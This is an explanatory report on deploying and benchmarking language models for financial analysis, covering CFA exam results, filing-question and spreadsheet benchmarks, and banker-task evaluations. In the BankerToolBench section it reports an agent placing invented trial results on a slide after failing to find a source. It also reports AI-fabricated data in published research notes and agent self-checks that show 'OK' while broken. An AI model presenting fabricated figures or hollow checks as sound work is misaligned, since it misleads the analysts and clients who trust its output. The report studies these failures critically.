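# From exam scores to use in finance: error tolerance, cost and the evaluation of language models for financial analysis

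## What language models do in finance and how they are tested

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text a user gives it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have tuned these models to answer questions, write documents and fill in spreadsheets. Banks, brokers and asset managers now use them for much of the reading and writing that goes into an investment decision.

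How well language models appear to do financial work depends a great deal on the test. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, found that six recent models passed mock versions of all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, which investment professionals usually spend years completing. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, gave nine models the tasks of junior investment bankers, and the bankers who reviewed the resulting files rated none ready to send without changes. More than half of the bankers would still use the output as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*.

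### The main uses

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. A quarter of its members now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA (2025) sorted the uses it saw into fourteen types, from translation to financial modeling. For thinking about errors, it is more useful to order them by how many people a wrong output must pass through before it reaches someone who could lose money by it.

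In search and extraction, an analyst asks for a figure, a date or a clause, and the model finds it in a pile of documents. This is one of the safer uses because a mistake first reaches an analyst, who can check it against the source. For American companies, the most important documents are the 10-K and the 10-Q. The 10-K is the annual report that a listed company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, with audited accounts and a description of the business and its risks. The 10-Q is a shorter quarterly report with unaudited accounts. Models also search contracts. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story and so partly an advertisement, describes how the software company Hebbia uses Anthropic's Claude models to extract covenants, the restrictions that a lender places on a borrower, from credit agreements hundreds of pages long. Hebbia puts each answer in its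 own cell of a grid so that users can trace it.

Summaries are a little riskier. They belong to the most common category of use among FINRA's members, "summarization and information extraction", according to *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report. A reader can look up a number that appears in a summary, but will notice a missing risk only by going back to the original, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Citigroup's tool for this, Citi Stylus, has reached 87% of the bank's employees, its chief information officer told Kell (2026), in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI*. That figure counts the people who have taken up the tool but doesn't measure how much they rely on it. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise some skepticism about banks' adoption claims, since the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no good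 way to measure the return.

Analysts also build valuation models in spreadsheets. A discounted cash flow (DCF) model estimates what a business is worth by forecasting the cash it will produce each year and discounting each year's amount, because later, less certain money is worth less today. A leveraged buyout (LBO) model estimates what an investor would earn by buying a company mostly with borrowed money, paying down the debt with the company's cash, and selling the company some years later.

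Small errors in these models can have large effects. Suppose a business will produce $100 million in cash next year, that cash will grow by 2% a year forever, and the discount rate is 9%. The usual formula divides next year's cash by the discount rate minus the growth rate, which gives about $1,429 million. If an analyst types 3% for growth instead, the answer is $1,667 million, a sixth more, and nothing on the sheet looks wrong. The wrong value then goes into the slides, which a senior banker may present without opening the spreadsheet.

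Vendors are pushing hard into this kind of work. In September 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, which connects its GPT-6 Astra model to data from firms such as PitchBook and Crunchbase (Lucy, 2026, *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*). A month earlier, OpenAI's *Model ML completes finance work more efficiently with GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presented results from Model ML, a startup that uses OpenAI's models in its software for making slide decks and workbooks. On Model ML's own benchmark, 43.3% of the decks made with GPT‑5.6 Sol were ready for substantive review, against 26.7% for a rival model from Anthropic. Although these figures were published by a vendor and come from its customer's benchmark, they still show that more than half of the decks were not good enough for a professional to begin reviewing them.

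Research notes reach investors who had no part in writing them. Li (2026), in *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师*, a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, described analysts at Chinese brokerages who signed and published notes containing policy information and industry data that an AI system had made up. Some of the notes misdated policies, and some cited data that nobody could trace to a source. The Securities Association of China now forbids analysts from using AI-generated data, views or conclusions they have not verified.

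Banks are also starting to use AI to advise clients. Citigroup introduced an AI wealth advisor called Citi Sky in April 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, Morgan Stanley planned to start testing round-the-clock client assistants later in the summer, though its head of AI for wealth management said that they would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. At UBS, software agents send human advisors thousands of alerts a day, for instance that a client's annuity is about to mature, and can carry out trades once an advisor approves them. Letting agents carry out trades is in tension with the practices FINRA suggests for 2027, which include keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether.

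### Analysis and advice

The order above does not show the difference between analysis and advice. Analysis is output that a professional reads, can check against its sources, and is responsible for, while advice is output that a client may act on. The same sentence can be either. An analyst who reads "Most of this fund's loans rarely trade" in a memo should check the fund's accounts, but a retired client who reads it in a chat window may sell. Clients seldom have the documents or the training to catch a mistake, which is one reason the law places duties on the firms that advise them.

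Some outputs start as analysis and become advice. A UBS alert is analysis while the advisor is weighing it, and it becomes advice when the advisor passes it on. A published research note is hard to classify for a similar reason, because the analyst can check it but most readers won't.

Keeping analysis checkable also takes some effort. Lozovoy (2026), in *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process*, describes a research process that keeps filing evidence, calculations and investment judgment separate, tried so far on about twenty companies over one quarter. The failures were mostly mundane. In one, an AI agent wrote two sentences as a working thought, they got into a governance record without being marked as provisional, and later agents treated them as an approved rule. A person could have read all of this, but the mistake remained until it blocked a piece of work. The Chinese analysts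 could have checked their notes too. Classing an output as analysis only helps if someone on the staff checks it.

### Tokens, reasoning models and agents

Providers charge for models by the token, a short piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. They set one price for input, the text that the user sends, and a higher one for output, the text that the model produces. The cost of a single request is then

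cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, sending a 100,000-token 10-K costs 30 cents, and a 500-token answer adds less than one cent. Nearly all the cost of a simple lookup therefore comes from the input.

Reasoning models write a long intermediate text before the answer, in which they work through the problem and sometimes correct themselves, and providers generally bill that text as output. If the model uses 10,000 tokens this way on the same question, the price rises from about 31 cents to about 46 cents. The extra tokens often improve accuracy on problems with several steps of calculation, but they help much less when the only difficulty is finding the right page.

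An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search, a calculator or a spreadsheet. At each step the software usually sends the model everything that has happened so far, so the token count rises quickly. Many providers discount repeated input. Model ML's agent used an average of 2.44 million tokens per Excel workbook.

The cost of running a model depends on its price per token as well as the number of tokens it uses, and prices differ widely between models. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) is a benchmark of core tasks for financial analysts. On its leaderboard of October 29, 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max scored 59.96% with 1.17 million tokens per test, at a cost of $0.76. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a similar score (58.88%) and token count (1.09 million) but cost $8.35, eleven times as much. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored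 65.40% at a cost of $4.38.

Errors can also build up when an agent works in steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes twenty steps without a mistake only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). This is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and an agent sometimes catches its own mistakes. FINRA has the same worry about agents, especially when a hallucination (an invented statement presented as fact) enters at an early step and later steps rely on it.

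### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models on equal terms. The simplest kind has an answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and the error rate is the remaining share, so 95% accuracy means a 5% error rate. Exam-style accuracy is accuracy on this kind of test, where the examiner supplies the information and already knows the answer.

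A relative gain in accuracy doesn't show what share of errors was removed unless the starting score is known. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 brought a relative gain of about 20% on Hebbia's test of answering questions and finding citations. That could mean a rise from 50% to 60%, which removes a fifth of the errors, or one from 80% to 96%, which removes four-fifths. Someone who has to check the answers would notice a very large difference.

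A slide deck or a valuation has no single right answer, so testers use a rubric, a list of weighted checks. Lau and colleagues weight a check at 10 if it is critical, 5 if major, 3 if minor and 1 if nice to have. On a rubric with one check of each weight, 19 points in total, a workbook that got only the company's value wrong, a critical check, would earn 9 points, or 47%. A workbook whose only fault was a poor choice of colors, a nice-to-have check, would earn 18 points, or 95%.

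Those percentages are partial-credit scores. Under all-pass scoring, which gives credit only when a file meets every check, both workbooks get zero. A tester can instead make the valuation check mandatory, so that any file that fails it gets zero. The workbook with the wrong value then loses all its credit and the badly colored one keeps its 95%, which is probably closest to how a banker would judge them.

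The choice of scoring rule can change how models compare. In Model ML's Excel test, GPT‑5.6 Sol got 83.3% of the key figures right on average, but only 50% of its workbooks had every key figure right. The older GPT-5.5 also averaged 83.3%, but 60% of its workbooks were fully correct because its mistakes fell in fewer files. The older model did better for an analyst who has to throw out or repair any workbook with a wrong figure. I would not put much weight on that gap, because the test may have had as few as thirty workbooks, in which case ten points is three files.

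Having experts apply the rubric is slow and expensive, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. The judge's own errors then affect the scores. Patel and colleagues used the model o4-mini to mark the written answers in their mock exams, giving it the case, a reference answer and a grading guide. They warned that automated graders may favor longer answers, so part of a model's gain on essays could come from writing more.

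A firm that wants to use one of these models needs to answer three questions that it can't answer from a leaderboard. The first is which errors it can tolerate in the task, given who will read the output and what they might do with it. The second is how much extra accuracy is worth, when one model can cost eleven times as much per run as another with the same score. The third is how to find out the error rate it is getting on its own documents, with its own staff doing the checking.

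## What a pass on the CFA exams measures

Candidates must pass three exams to earn the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charter from CFA Institute, a professional association. According to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program candidate exam results* (2026), 39% of candidates passed Level I and 43% passed Level II in May 2026, while 50% passed Level III in February. Successful candidates report studying more than 300 hours for each level. An employer can therefore learn a good deal about a person from a pass, but may not be able to draw the same conclusions from a model's pass.

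### The three levels and their pass marks

Level I covers key terms, concepts and formulas. CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level I exam* lists 180 separate multiple-choice questions, with about 90 seconds for each. Level II questions come in sets, and each set opens with a vignette, a case description that often includes tables. CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level II exam* lists 88 multiple-choice questions in 22 sets. Level III centers on managing portfolios, and half of its points come from written answers. CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level III exam* describes 11 multiple-choice sets and 11 essay sets, with each set worth 12 points. The multiple-choice questions offer three options, and a wrong answer loses no more points than a blank.

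CFA Institute does not publish the percentage of correct answers that a candidate needs. Panels of charterholders recommend a pass mark using the modified Angoff method, in which they estimate how likely a barely competent candidate would be to answer each question correctly. The sum of these estimates is the recommended mark, and the Institute's Board of Governors makes the final decision. Versions of the exam differ slightly in difficulty, so the Institute adjusts the number of correct answers needed and reports results on a fixed scale. The pass mark at Level I is always 1600 on a scale from 1000 to 1900, as CFA Institute's *Understanding your exam results* explains. No topic has its own minimum score, though performance on ethics can decide whether a borderline candidate passes.

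Researchers who test models have to guess the pass mark. Patel and colleagues required 70% overall and 60% in each topic at Level I, and 60% overall and 50% in each topic at Level II. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, used nearly the same rule and traced it to online forum discussions. For Level III, Patel and colleagues used an estimate of 63% from the exam-preparation site 300Hours.

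*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) relied on the same site, but it gives the Level III pass mark as 63% in its introduction and conclusion and as 65% in its results. Palmyra-fin, a model that the company Writer tuned for finance, scored 63.4%, which is a pass only at the lower mark. The leading models cleared both marks easily.

### How the scores rose

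In 2023 Callanan and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 mock versions of Levels I and II. According to Patel and colleagues, ChatGPT failed both and GPT-4 passed only Level I. *The State of the Art of Large Language Models* (Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on all three levels. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus passed Levels I and II even with the pass mark at 70%, but no model passed Level III. GPT-4o came closest with 55.0% overall, scoring 63.4% on the multiple-choice questions and 46.2% on the essays. Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions (65.8%) but earned only 6.8% of the essay points. Models often defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it to the case.

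The essays stopped being a barrier in 2025. Shetty and colleagues gave 23 models a commercial mock exam for Level III, with 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall score, 79.1%. This score is somewhat inflated, because Shetty and colleagues tried several prompting methods on each model and took its best result on each half of the exam. o4-mini's 75.0% on multiple choice and 83.2% on essays came from different methods, but someone using the model at work would have to pick a method before knowing which answers were right. A certified human grader also graded a set of the essays, giving higher scores on average than the model that did the main grading, and the leading models still passed.

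Patel and colleagues published their results in December 2025. They used 980 questions: 540 at Level I, 176 at Level II and 264 at Level III. Of the six newer models that passed every level, Gemini 3.0 Pro did best on Level I, with 97.6%, and on the written answers at Level III, with 92.0% of the points, while GPT-5 led on Level II with 94.3%. (In their abstract, Patel and colleagues attach the 97.6% to Level II, but their detailed results place it at Level I.)

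Patel and colleagues also retested GPT-4o, which earned 66.7% on the Level III essays, compared with the 46.2% that Mahfouz and colleagues had found. They attributed this large difference, on nominally the same test of the same model, to a newer mock exam and a later version of the model. The grading had also changed, from a model's marks checked by a human charterholder to a model's marks alone.

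Ethics remained the weak subject. At Level II, four of the six newer models got 17% to 21% of the ethics questions wrong, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 got 46% wrong. All six answered every question on quantitative methods and economics correctly. In one ethics case, an analyst and his supervisor built a portfolio model for their own use and showed it to their employer. After the employer turned it down, they sold it to a pension manager and then disclosed the sale. GPT-5 concluded that both had broken the rules because they lacked prior written consent. According to the answer key, neither had, because they had told their employer about the model and offered it to the employer first.

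Models can also take the exam with access to the curriculum. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini 1,560 multiple-choice questions from CFA Institute's own mock exams, first alone and then with retrieval. With retrieval, the model wrote a short summary of the question and a list of keywords, software used these to find five passages in the official curriculum, and the model answered with those passages in its prompt. Retrieval did not improve o1's Level I score, which was already 94.78%, but it raised o1's Level III score from 79.09% to 87.73%, a net gain of 19 questions out of 220. o3-mini's score on Level II ethics stayed at 58.33%.

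The gain at Level III came under favorable conditions, because the software searched only the part of the exam's source textbook on the right topic. Retrieval helped much less in a larger test from August 2026. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave models financial formulas as short computer functions. With DeepSeek-R1, this corrected 505 wrong answers but made 538 right answers wrong.

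*FinExam-10K* has 10,198 questions from preparation materials for the CFA exams and the Financial Risk Manager certification. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 85.29%, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 84.75%. Their Level II scores were far below those Patel and colleagues found for older models, as the table shows.

| Study | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, essays |
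|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahfouz and colleagues | 88.1% | 77.8% | 65.8% | 46.2% |
| Yao and colleagues, with retrieval | 94.8% | 91.4% | 87.7% | not tested |
| Shetty and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| Patel and colleagues | 97.6% | 94.3% | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | 91.0% | 71.7% | 78.1% | not tested |

*Best score by any model in each study. The studies used different questions.*

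Damaged questions are probably the main reason for the low 2026 scores. During preparation, 2,573 questions were separated from their shared case text or table, so the models had to answer without it. Missing text does not explain every failure, though, because all 17 models also got the same 47 questions wrong when the text was complete.

### How exact the scores are

An exam is a sample of the questions that the examiners could have set, so a different sample would have given a different score. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is about

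1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The leading models scored about 75% on the 60 multiple-choice questions in Shetty and colleagues' test. At that score, the standard error is 0.056 and the margin of error is 11 points either way, so a model's accuracy on questions of this kind could be anywhere from 64% to 86%. The leading models' scores ranged from 71.67% (43 correct answers) to 76.67% (46), which is too close to rank the models. The true margin is probably wider, because the questions came in groups of six about the same case, and misreading one case can lead to several wrong answers.

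Larger tests give more precise scores. On the 540 Level I questions that Patel and colleagues used, the margin of error around 97.6% is only 1.3 points. Scores for single topics are much less certain. Five wrong answers out of 24 ethics questions is an error rate of 21%, but the 95% interval (by a formula better suited to small samples) runs from 9% to 40%. It seems safe to say that ethics is harder for models than economics, because all six models scored lower on it, but the size of the gap is much less clear.

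Mistakes in the answer key matter more as scores approach 100%. GPT-5 was marked wrong on a Level I question about Modigliani and Miller's first proposition, which holds that, without taxes, a company's value doesn't depend on its mix of debt and equity. GPT-5 chose the statement that a rising cost of equity exactly offsets the use of cheaper debt. The correct answer, according to the key, was that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases, but textbooks usually present that as the second proposition, so a finance professor could reasonably prefer GPT-5's answer.

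Something similar may explain a few of Lin and colleagues' results. On 41 questions, all 17 models chose the same wrong option. Either the models share a misconception or the answer key is wrong, although a team with finance qualifications reviewed every question. If it is a misconception, a vote among several models would not catch it.

Models may also have seen the questions before. Patel and colleagues used recent, paywalled mock exams, but they could not rule out that paraphrases had reached the models' training data. Lin and colleagues keep 5,088 of their questions private for this reason.

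### Why the score does not carry over to work

Based on their exam results, Yao and colleagues recommended that firms use o1 for high-stakes work, including investment recommendations to clients, and o3-mini for routine tasks, with human oversight of all consequential decisions. They also suggested that ethics scores above 93% made the stronger models reliable for monitoring compliance. Those scores come from Level I, where the ethics questions are short and stand alone. On Level II, o3-mini scored 58.33% on ethics questions based on longer cases, which are much more like a compliance department's work.

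*FIRE (2026)*, a benchmark that combines certification exams with practical financial scenarios, gives more direct evidence. All the models it covers scored high on the exams but showed limited proficiency in the scenarios. Several features of the exams help explain the gap.

The exam gives candidates the facts they need. At Level III, they must answer every question from the vignette, so they never have to find the right filing, notice that a company has restated last year's revenue, or decide whether a document is out of date. *FinExam-10K* accidentally shows how much models depend on being given the facts, because some of its questions had lost their case text. Of those, 41% ended up in the hardest group, which most models got wrong, compared with 5% of the complete questions. Part of that difference arises because case questions come from the harder levels. *RealFin (2026)* takes CFA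 questions and removes a condition that the answer depends on. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still scored 89.62% on the altered questions, so models can often handle missing information when a test is designed around it, but at work nobody tells them that something may be missing.

The three answer options also help the model. A model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/3 on average. On this simple account, a score of 75% means the model knew 62.5% of the answers, and a score of 60% means it knew 40%. The options also help the model check its arithmetic, since a result that matches none of them signals a mistake. An analyst filling in a blank spreadsheet cell has no such check. In 2024, models did clearly worse on the essay questions, which have no options, but the newest models have largely closed the gap, and Gemini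 3.0 Pro did better on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions.

Every multiple-choice question at Level III is worth three points, whether it concerns a definition or a decision about a client's retirement savings. Wrong answers carry no penalty, and CFA Institute advises candidates to answer every question. If an essay question calls for two reasons, examiners read only the first two, so a false third reason doesn't lower the score, though it could do serious harm in a memo to a client.

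Strength in one topic can make up for weakness in another. GPT-5 missed 9 of the 12 multiple-choice questions on performance measurement at Level III, one more than blind guessing would miss on average, and still passed the level comfortably. The other five models missed between five and eight. Twelve questions is a small sample, but a firm that wanted a model to assess its fund managers would have good reason to worry about a weakness that the overall pass doesn't show.

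The exam questions also don't depend on one another, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. In a valuation model, an error in the revenue forecast carries through to the cash flows and then to the value. By the same rough arithmetic as for agents, a language model that got each step right 94.3% of the time, GPT-5's score at Level II, would complete ten dependent steps without a mistake only about 56% of the time.

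The pass mark was meant for people. 300Hours describes the standard as doing better than a "just-competent" candidate. That is a sensible bar because the exams are only one requirement for the charter. Candidates also need 4,000 hours of qualifying work experience, at least two references and an annually renewed commitment to a code of ethics, according to CFA Institute (2025). New analysts usually work under someone who checks what they produce, and they tend to know which answers they guessed.

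Mahfouz and colleagues cite studies which found that CFA training improves analysts' job performance. Those studies concern people, and people who have the knowledge an exam tests tend to have other abilities too, such as finding the right page of a filing or sensing that a figure looks odd. A language model can recall the whole curriculum and still be poor at noticing that a table is in thousands rather than millions. When models began to pass, CFA Institute (2025) responded that a pass "does not equate to the contextual application, ethical orientation, or professional accountability" that it expects of charterholders. The Institute has an interest in defending its credential, but the evidence supports its claim on this point.

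### What the exams are good for

Exams have advantages over tests that resemble work more closely. They are cheap, because the questions already exist and a computer can mark most of the answers. Their scores can also be compared across models and years. Patel and colleagues gave the same Level I questions to four generations of OpenAI's models, which scored 64.4% (GPT-3.5), 80.9% (GPT-4), 90.6% (GPT-4o) and 96.7% (GPT-5) when prompted to reason step by step. The results are also hard to dispute, because an outside body defined what an analyst should know long before companies wanted to sell language models to banks, and a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, apart from the occasional disputed answer key.

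A low score is also more informative than a high one. A model that picks the wrong option when it has all the facts and only three choices is unlikely to do better when it must find the facts in filings and build the spreadsheet itself. In Yao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o got 44.7% of the calculation questions right, which is reason enough not to use its calculations unchecked.

Exams can also correct a buyer's assumption that a model specialized for finance will outperform a general-purpose one. Lin and colleagues tested five finance-specialized models. The best scored 68.07%, below GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, and the weakest scored 51.53%. Most of the five were small, so these results are weak evidence about whether specialization helps. But an afternoon of mock questions could show a firm that the specialized model it was considering scores lower than the alternatives.

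## Tests built from analysts' own work

Several groups have built tests that, unlike the CFA exams, do not supply facts or answer options. An agent must find the figures itself and produce what an analyst would, such as a sourced answer or a working valuation model. Scores are mostly lower than on the exams and depend heavily on how much credit graders give for partly correct work.

### Answering questions from company filings

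Finance Agent v2, from the evaluation company Vals AI, consists of 927 questions about listed companies. Financial experts reviewed the questions, and Vals set the difficulty at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. In one task the agent ranks large American banks by how far their capital exceeds the regulatory minimum. In another it reconciles the operating income in Honeywell's official accounts with the profit the company reports for its segments, and identifies which adjustments are new. Every question has a single correct answer and requires knowledge of industry conventions and facts from several sources, with the crucial detail often in a footnote.

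The agent has six tools, which let it search the Securities and Exchange Commission's database of filings, search the web, download a web page, query the pages it has downloaded, use a calculator and look up past share prices. It has two hours, and an answer that comes later scores zero. Each model answers the questions three times, and Vals reports the average.

A jury of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grades the answers against a rubric. Some checks are dealbreakers, usually a fact or number that the rest of the answer depends on, and an answer that fails one gets no credit. Other answers earn partial credit. Vals treats this partial-credit score as the main one and also publishes an all-pass score.

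In June 2026 Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%, and no model passed every check on more than 46% of the questions (the all-pass score). In the final results of October 29, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40% and an all-pass score of 55.79%. Vals also gives the leader's all-pass score as 50.88% in one place, but *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyers' guide from the software vendor AllMind, attributes that figure to the model that led on August 19. Vals has since moved to version 2.1, whose scores are not comparable with these.

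The two October scores together suggest what kind of mistakes the leader makes. The leader earned full marks on 55.79% of the questions, so the other 44.21% contributed only 9.61 points, an average of about 22% each. Most of those answers probably failed a dealbreaker and scored nothing, so a reviewer would find a wrong central number more often than a missing detail.

Scores fall as the number of steps rises. In June the best scores were above 70% for summarizing filings, calculating ratios from them and comparing earnings with forecasts. They were between 45% and 50% for comparing the valuations of similar companies and converting official profit to adjusted profit, both of which require reconciling several documents. No model scored above 23% on financial modeling or on analyzing the prices paid in past takeovers. On one discounted cash flow question, Claude Opus 4.7 passed most of the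 checks in 12 turns. The much smaller GPT 5.4 Nano took 34 turns, mostly doing one calculation at a time, and its final numbers were close but outside the tolerance.

Vals AI deliberately made v2 of its test harder, tightening the numerical tolerances and dropping the easy lookup categories. Claude Opus 4.7 led the previous version, *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), in May with 64.37%, but got about 52% on v2. The small rise in the leading score, from 64% on v1.1 in May to 65% on v2 in October, therefore understates how much models improved.

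### Building a financial model

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests how well AI agents build spreadsheets. Financial experts wrote its 103 tasks and built a correct workbook for each. Vals estimates that each task would take an expert at least five hours. The agent gets a written scenario and source files, such as a company's past accounts or a table of its customers. A good workbook must open cleanly in Excel, and a change to an input must carry through the whole model.

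The agent does each task twice. In template mode, it fills in a workbook that has the right layout but no values or formulas, and software compares the graded cells with those in the experts' workbook. In scratch mode, it starts without a template, and an LLM judge applies a rubric that covers numbers, formulas and presentation.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score on October 20, 76.67%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 75.94%. The order at the top means little because only 1.43 points separate the first four models. The benchmark has 51 tasks in seven equally weighted categories, so completely failing one workbook in one of the two modes lowers a model's score by about a point. Vals has since released version 1.1 with a different judge. Vals also warns that a high score on this benchmark means substantial but incomplete work that is not ready for clients.

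In scratch mode, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks. Nearly every model shows a similar gap, because a formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even when the values in those cells are wrong. Suppose an agent has to forecast revenue for five years at 5% growth, starting from last year's $500 million, and take 10% of each year's revenue as cash flow. If it copies $480 million from the wrong column, all ten formulas pass and all ten numbers fail. A reviewer who reads only the formulas would miss the error, so it makes sense to trace the inputs to their sources first.

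The same mechanism explains why nearly all the agents score worst on LBO and DCF models. In an LBO model, the purchase price helps determine how much the buyer borrows, the debt determines the interest, and the interest reduces the cash left to repay debt, which changes the next year's interest. An early mistake therefore affects every later year and the final return. Summaries of a company's customer data involve shorter chains of calculations, so a mistake in one table usually doesn't affect the others. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% on both LBO and DCF models and 87% on the summaries.

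Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested much longer chains in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks written by finance experts, and they estimate that the longest would take an experienced modeler 33 hours. The agent gets a workbook with instructions, assumptions and questions, along with a house style guide like those firms give their staff. It must build the financial model and answer the questions.

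In one task the agent forecasts a company's three financial statements for each of 3,653 days, values the company and answers 130 questions. No step is very hard, but an agent that skips one still gets a plausible number. For example, Excel's net present value function discounts the cash flows to December 31, 2026, while the task requires a value on July 20, 2027. At a discount rate of 9%, an agent that doesn't adjust for those 201 days gets a value almost 5% too low.

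Poeltl and colleagues tested 20 agents, and only Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork answered all 130 questions correctly. Its workbook still failed, because the agent had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon and the workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially. A banker whose deal slipped by three months would have had to repair the workbook by hand.

Across the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex had the highest pass rate, 16%. A workbook passes only if every answer is right and it has at most a few violations of the other criteria, such as readable formulas and clearly labeled units. Scores for accuracy alone were higher, with the top agent getting every answer right on 59% of tasks of medium difficulty or above and on 45% of the hardest group.

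Poeltl and colleagues also looked for the cause of each numerical failure. Misread instructions accounted for 44%, as when an agent paid a full monthly salary twice a month. Another 28% came from poor professional judgment, such as comparing a gross profit that includes other income with a budget figure that leaves it out. Among the Claude and GPT agents, these two causes made up 85% of the failures. Better models have mostly stopped making mistakes in building and delivering the file. Their remaining errors are harder to spot because the spreadsheet works, but its result is for a slightly different question from the one asked.

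The agents' own checks gave little protection against errors. On one task, GPT-6 Astra forecast a figure as the average of the past five years and then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which an average always does. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, the main error flag could show "OK" while some of the checks beneath it were broken.

### Producing a banker's files

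BankerToolBench comes closest to a complete assignment. Of the 502 current and former investment bankers who contributed, 330 took part in surveys or interviews about junior bankers' work, and 172 created the tasks and the grading material. The task writers based each task on a job they had done at a bank, completed the task themselves and wrote a rubric for it. At least three colleagues reviewed the result. The 100 tasks took the bankers five hours on average and up to 21.

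The agent gets a request worded much like a senior banker's, a folder of files, and access to market data and company filings. It has to choose the method and many of the assumptions. It may have to deliver a workbook, a slide deck and a report that agree with one another. An automated grader then marks the work against an average of 150 checks.

GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models that Lau and colleagues tested, earned about 58% of the weighted points. It passed every critical check on 2% of the tasks, and no other model did so on more than 1%. The finding that no file was ready to send comes from a smaller exercise, in which 21 bankers gave 172 ratings to files from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

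Lau and colleagues also defined a more lenient pass mark of 80%. Files that reached it were 3.35 times as likely as the others to be rated "needs light edits" or better. GPT-5.4 passed 16% of the tasks by this standard, and the figure fell only to 13% when all three of its runs on a task had to pass.

That small drop shows that GPT-5.4 passed nearly the same tasks each time. If it had a 16% chance on every task and each run were independent, it would pass only 0.4% of them three times in a row (0.16³). A bank could therefore learn which kinds of assignment to give it, but would gain little by running it again on the others. Most of the other models were less consistent. Taking the best of three attempts raised their pass rates considerably, but a person would have to work out which attempt was best.

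Many of the failures would be hard to see in a quick review. In a merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue. In another task, the agent had to show how Datadog's purchase of PagerDuty would affect earnings per share under different ways of paying for it. It did the arithmetic in a separate program and pasted the results into the spreadsheet, so they didn't update when the purchase price changed. For a table comparing drugs, the agent noted that it needed a better source on one of them, found no filings, and put invented trial results on the slide.

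Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made files that looked polished, but it typed in most of the key values in its spreadsheets as numbers instead of calculating them with formulas. Some bankers who compared files side by side later admitted they had missed this.

Models released since April would probably do better. One of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 52.62% on the Excel Modeling Benchmark, compared with 75.24% for Gemini 4 Argon. The remaining gap still seems large, since the best pass rate on MBABench-2.0, which also sets a demanding standard, was only 16% in October, with newer models.

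### Requests without an answer key

Many requests to analysts have no single right answer. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) draws 230 questions, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English, from more than 38,000 recorded user requests. Some ask for a fact, and others for a full analysis of a company or an investment plan. The agent answers in writing.

A model drafts the rubric from the question alone. An audit then splits each answer into separate factual claims. The auditing model checks each claim against the record of what the agent retrieved and calculated, and against outside evidence where that record is not enough. Zhou and colleagues call a claim a hallucination only if the agent's record does not support it and outside evidence contradicts it.

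GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, scored highest, with 89.20 out of 100. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a program called Pi, would have ranked first without the audit. The audit lowered its score by 7.58 points and moved it to fourth place, because 41.7% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, compared with 3.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the audit reversed the order of two answers, experts agreed with the new order 66.1% of the time and with the old one 19.9%.

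A model could find the right data and still make a mistake. When asked about the toy company Pop Mart, Kimi K3 retrieved prices showing that the shares had fallen about 17% since the start of the year, but wrote that they had risen 16.6%. Average quality scores also fell as the requests became more complex, from 89.44 for direct lookups to 79.18 for comprehensive research and investment decisions.

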